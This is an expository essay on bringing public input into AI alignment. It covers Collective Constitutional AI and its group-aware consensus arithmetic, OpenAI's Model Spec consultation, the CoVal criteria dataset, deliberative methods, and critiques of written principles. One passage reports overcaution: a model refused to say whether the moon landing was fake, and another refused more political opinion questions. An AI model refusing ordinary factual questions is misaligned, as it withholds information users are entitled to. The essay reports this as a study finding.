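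Before adding countries, a developer should vary the candidate answers, because this costs almost nothing and benefits every panel. Zhang and colleagues found about as much variety within each country as across all five countries studied, at least on everyday requests, so a single national sample with well-chosen answers may capture much of the disagreement. The case for more countries is stronger on subjects such as religion and family, where national differences are larger, and in places where the assistant has many users. The choice of countries matters more than the number. None of the five countries in Community Alignment is in Africa or the Middle East, so a developer who spent $788,000 on the same five would still have no ratings from either region.

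## Asking the public to write the rules

Even a panel of 7,500 people in five countries only chooses between answers. It has no say in the instructions that raters follow, or in the principles that a judging model applies in their place. Those principles matter more as models do more of the grading. If a constitution tells the judging model to prefer answers that respect family duty, that sentence can affect every comparison about ageing parents, whereas a rater affects only the comparisons she makes. Some researchers therefore want the public to help write the principles.

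Written principles are also easier to dispute than crowdworkers' unexplained choices, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues. Someone who dislikes the sentence about family duty can point to it and propose another.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues trained what they believe was the first language model to learn from principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. The team, mostly from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They did not match by race because the survey company's tools did not cover it. They also turned away people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58 per cent of Americans had heard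 of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as reporting crimes to the police, which left 275 statements.

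Polis's software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to more than the reported 1,002.) For each statement, Huang and colleagues calculated its group-aware consensus, which is the chance that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same chance for the other group:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

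In this invented example, group A makes up 65 per cent of the participants.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should tell carers where to get help | 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 |
| The AI should encourage people to care for parents at home | 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 |

Three-quarters of the participants support the second statement, but it would not have entered the constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, which requires about 85 per cent support if both groups agree equally often. The rule therefore protects a minority that votes as a bloc, but only if the software detects it. Suppose one person in ten in each group is caring for a parent, and all of these carers reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement still passes, with a GAC of 0.81. More groups also make the cut-off harder to reach. With five groups instead of two,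 85 per cent support in each would give a GAC of only 0.44.

Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off only to make the two texts comparable. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. Chance also affected which statements passed. If participants' votes had been spread evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received about 140, and a GAC near the cut-off would have had a margin of error of roughly 0.11. The median statement scored 0.70, so many statements probably lay within that margin of the cut-off.

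Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a judging model. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### How the public's text changed the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness. The two constitutions shared only about half of their concepts. The public's constitution gave more weight to impartiality and to accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

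| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues call the difference in harmlessness only just significant. Its direction is unclear because their table labels the row "harmfulness". The difference is small in either direction, and the scores for knowledge and mathematics are nearly identical.

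The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test measures how often a model relies on a stereotype when a question gives too little information to answer it. The model trained on the public's constitution scored lower for bias in all nine categories, including age, race and disability. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

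It also behaved differently on disputed subjects. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, it apparently refused more often than the other model, and its answers matched those of every US political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points. An emphasis on objectivity could explain both results, since it favours giving evidence on factual questions and staying out of politics.

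These results are good evidence that using the public's principles need not make a model less capable, but weaker evidence that public authorship reduces bias. Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference could come from chance in training. A constitution written by a developer might also bring the same improvement if it emphasized impartiality as strongly. The study did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had still not investigated this.

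Staff chose the population, the opening statements, what to delete, the cut-off, and how to merge and reword the rest. Merging matters because repeating an idea in a constitution can give it more influence in training. Anthropic's constitution used the word "harmless" six times, but the team combined repeated ideas in the public's version. They also gave every principle equal weight, however strongly people felt about it, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

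### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

OpenAI started from an existing document and looked for places where the public disagreed with it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of a larger effort to turn such input into changes to the document. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

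Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, reviewed between 5 and 20 requests that OpenAI had written to raise subjective questions. They ranked four answers to each request and explained their rankings. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions on how best to respond. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and OpenAI compared its rankings with the participants'.

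GPT-5 and the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The overall figure is weaker evidence about the Model Spec than it seems, because GPT-5 had already learned from data on human preferences and might have agreed with participants nearly as often without the document. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec. Researchers could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec and measuring how far agreement falls.

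OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording. In one, a model searched for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the GPT-5 rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference, but reading every response becomes impractical for a researcher as the number of participants grows.

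OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, one adopted change clarified that the assistant may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the politician, party or campaign it concerns. OpenAI kept the rule against exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. That summary and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both report that many participants wanted the assistant to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

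### Criteria for a single request

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed use of the same exercise. It includes the participants' criteria for judging answers to each request. Participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

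One request came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The criteria included warning him about the legal risks, objecting on moral grounds, and keeping a neutral tone. A constitution that only required "respect" would leave open whether the model should object or stay neutral.

A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. For the manager, it kept the legal warning and a challenge to the stereotype but dropped the neutral tone. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. The full version keeps the disagreement, but combining its criteria into one score requires another debatable rule. Each criterion that an answer meets contributes

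average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

before the total is scaled by the highest achievable score. Only its author rates an added criterion. If that person gives it a 10, it counts for 10, while a ready-made criterion that 16 people rate at 4 on average counts for 8. One enthusiast can therefore outweigh sixteen people who mildly agree with each other.

To test the scores, 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. They preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, and the scores matched their combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. The two versions of the dataset did about equally well. The criteria therefore predict the group's combined ranking better than an individual's preferences. Wang and colleagues' study of offensiveness ratings found the same pattern for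 predictions based on demographic information.

### Discussing before deciding

Surveys and Polis mostly record opinions that people already hold or form on the spot. OpenAI's participants could approve erotica without having to think about children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Deliberation, as in citizens' juries and assemblies, gives people time, information and each other's arguments before they decide. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants talk to one another could have produced more reflective public input.

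Meta has applied the idea to AI in its community forums, in which members of the public read briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Researchers survey the participants before and after to see whether their opinions change. The "Habermas machine", which Tessler and colleagues tested in 2024, uses a language model as the mediator. Each member of a group writes an opinion, and the model drafts statements that the whole group might accept. The members then rank and criticise the drafts, and the model uses their feedback to write a better statement.

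Discussing a rule on how an assistant should advise families about dementia could reveal considerations that a vote on a short statement would miss. A participant who firmly supports care at home might hear from a woman whose health collapsed while she was nursing her husband. The participant might still support care at home, but want the assistant to first ask how the carer is coping. A developer could then write that condition into the rule.

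Deliberation takes far more of each person's time than a survey does, so the groups are usually smaller. The people who write the briefing material or train the mediating model can steer the result. Participants who have spent a weekend on a question also no longer resemble the public they came from, so their rule might surprise users who never heard the arguments. Developers can partly check for steering by giving separate groups briefings from different authors and comparing the rules the groups write.

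### How much a short principle settles

Huang and colleagues conclude that there is common ground among the public on how chatbots should behave. For the typical statement in their exercise, the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" were 75 percentage points apart. By contrast, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the PRISM data, calls the consensus behind a single aligned model an illusion and finds open disagreement about guardrails and about how human a chatbot should seem.

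Both can be true, because people agree more on general statements than on how to apply them. Almost everyone wants an assistant to be respectful. But when a son asks whether to move his father into a care home, one person thinks respect means accepting his family's customs, and another thinks it means telling him frankly that his father is no longer safe at home. Selecting statements by consensus favours wording that hides this kind of conflict, and the model then has to resolve it during training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* recommends asking people about specific values and their trade-offs, including possible losses of accuracy.

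In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop this into a criticism of "values-as-text", meaning approaches such as constitutions and the Model Spec. These approaches use words without any commitment to what values are or how they fit together, and rely on a language model to interpret them. This format does not distinguish a lasting value from a political slogan. The authors give the example of automated moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs once used against them, and say that developers end up constantly patching vague principles when new situations expose their failures.

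Edelman and colleagues prefer "thick models of value", which would represent values in more structured form, including how one value supports another. For instance, a person might value health so that she can be there for her children. An assistant that knew this could distinguish living well from merely living longer. The criticism applies even more strongly to ordinary ratings, which record no reasons. But Edelman and colleagues describe their alternative as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

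Developers can address part of the criticism by writing fuller principles. They can explain the reasons for a principle, as Anthropic's 2026 constitution does at length. They can also add worked cases, as Huang and colleagues suggest, or criteria for particular requests, as in *CoVal*. *C3AI* cites earlier research which found that a few very general principles were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. So the vagueness of short principles is a smaller problem for preventing obvious harm than for advising a family about dementia. Even detailed principles, like laws, need interpretation in new cases, and an AI constitution has no independent court to interpret it. A developer could partly fill that gap by showing the people who wrote the principles a sample of the model's difficult decisions and asking whether those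 decisions match what they meant.

### Consultation without power

OpenAI decided which changes to adopt and did not take its final proposals back to participants. It also says it is less likely to accept changes to rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. A company that adopts only the suggestions it already likes can advertise that it consulted 1,000 people without giving up any control.

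Participants in such exercises notice when they have no influence. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), people who could neither express their views nor see how votes were added up described the process as hollow. Others said that seeing the votes made the result seem legitimate, and some asked for an explanation of why a proposal had failed. But openness did not satisfy everybody, and one participant admitted to questioning the process only when a proposal failed.

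Defenders can reply that public advice is useful even when it isn't binding. OpenAI's participants exposed unclear wording, and the company published its data and gave reasons for rejecting popular proposals, so outsiders can criticise its choices. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026), a survey that covers attempts to democratise alignment, concluded that developers had explored public input without meaningfully adopting it. A company could make a stronger commitment by announcing in advance which questions the public will settle and accepting the result. It could start with questions where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as how readily the assistant offers an opinion on family disputes.

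### The case for expert judgement

Giving a public the final say would carry risks too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that a collective constitution is a form of majority rule, which also governs people who voted against it. Group-aware consensus makes it less likely that rules will be imposed on people who oppose them, but does not prevent it, and both groups may support something harmful. The request for tailored political content, for example, was popular but carries serious risks. OpenAI's current *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit messages aimed at individuals or segments of voters, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out.

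OpenAI argues that participants could not have judged this risk from the material they saw. They compared single answers, and one persuasive letter to one voter looks harmless. The danger comes from producing millions of such letters, and assessing it requires knowing how people misuse the service and how well a model can infer their intentions. Developers and outside experts know more about this than the public does, and the developer is also responsible if something goes wrong.

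This is a good argument for letting experts estimate consequences, but not for letting them decide how much risk is worth accepting. A developer also has commercial interests, so it may be tempted to call an expensive proposal unsafe. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes combining public will with expert intelligence. Independent experts could publish their estimate of how much tailored political content would increase manipulation, and a public panel could decide whether the benefits justify that increase. For biological weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic, the developer or the law should set the limit beforehand. The public could still ask for stricter limits or challenge the evidence.

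### People outside the room

No sample includes everyone whom the rules affect. Huang and colleagues say that their constitution cannot represent people outside the United States, and they do not call it the will of the American public either. OpenAI's exercise covered more countries but excluded people who don't read English. Someone like Mona, the hypothetical Egyptian woman caring for her father, probably would not have taken part in either.

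A better sample solves only part of this problem. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing convenient groups of raters with panels chosen by a transparent lottery that meets demographic quotas, but acknowledges that representativeness alone does not make a process democratic. Women in small Egyptian towns would also need a way to object once the rules were in use, because some harms appear only then. Developers can let communities set their own defaults, as OpenAI suggests it may do, but a rule that protects third parties can't depend on which community the user belongs to.

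People's values also change after the vote. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose personal assistants learn their values and then influence them in return. In the model, suitable values shift at speed v as conditions change, and people adapt at rate w. The assistant updates its picture of the user at rate λ and pulls the user towards that picture with strength α. If conditions change steadily, the equations imply that people's values end up behind by

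(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

leaving aside social influence and random variation. With α at 0.1, an assistant that updates its picture by 10 per cent at each step doubles the delay, and one that updates it by 1 per cent makes the delay eleven times as long.

The model assumes that some set of values is best for each set of conditions, which many people would dispute, and it describes personal assistants rather than shared constitutions. But a constitution that nobody revises resembles an assistant with a very low λ, and it could hold back many users at once. For example, a panel might endorse care at home when good nursing homes are scarce, and ten years later there might be plenty. If assistants still recommend care at home, they may help keep that opinion common, and a new survey would then seem to confirm the old rule. A developer that asks the public for rules should therefore set a date to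 ask again, and should include people who rarely use the assistant so that it can compare their views with those of regular users.
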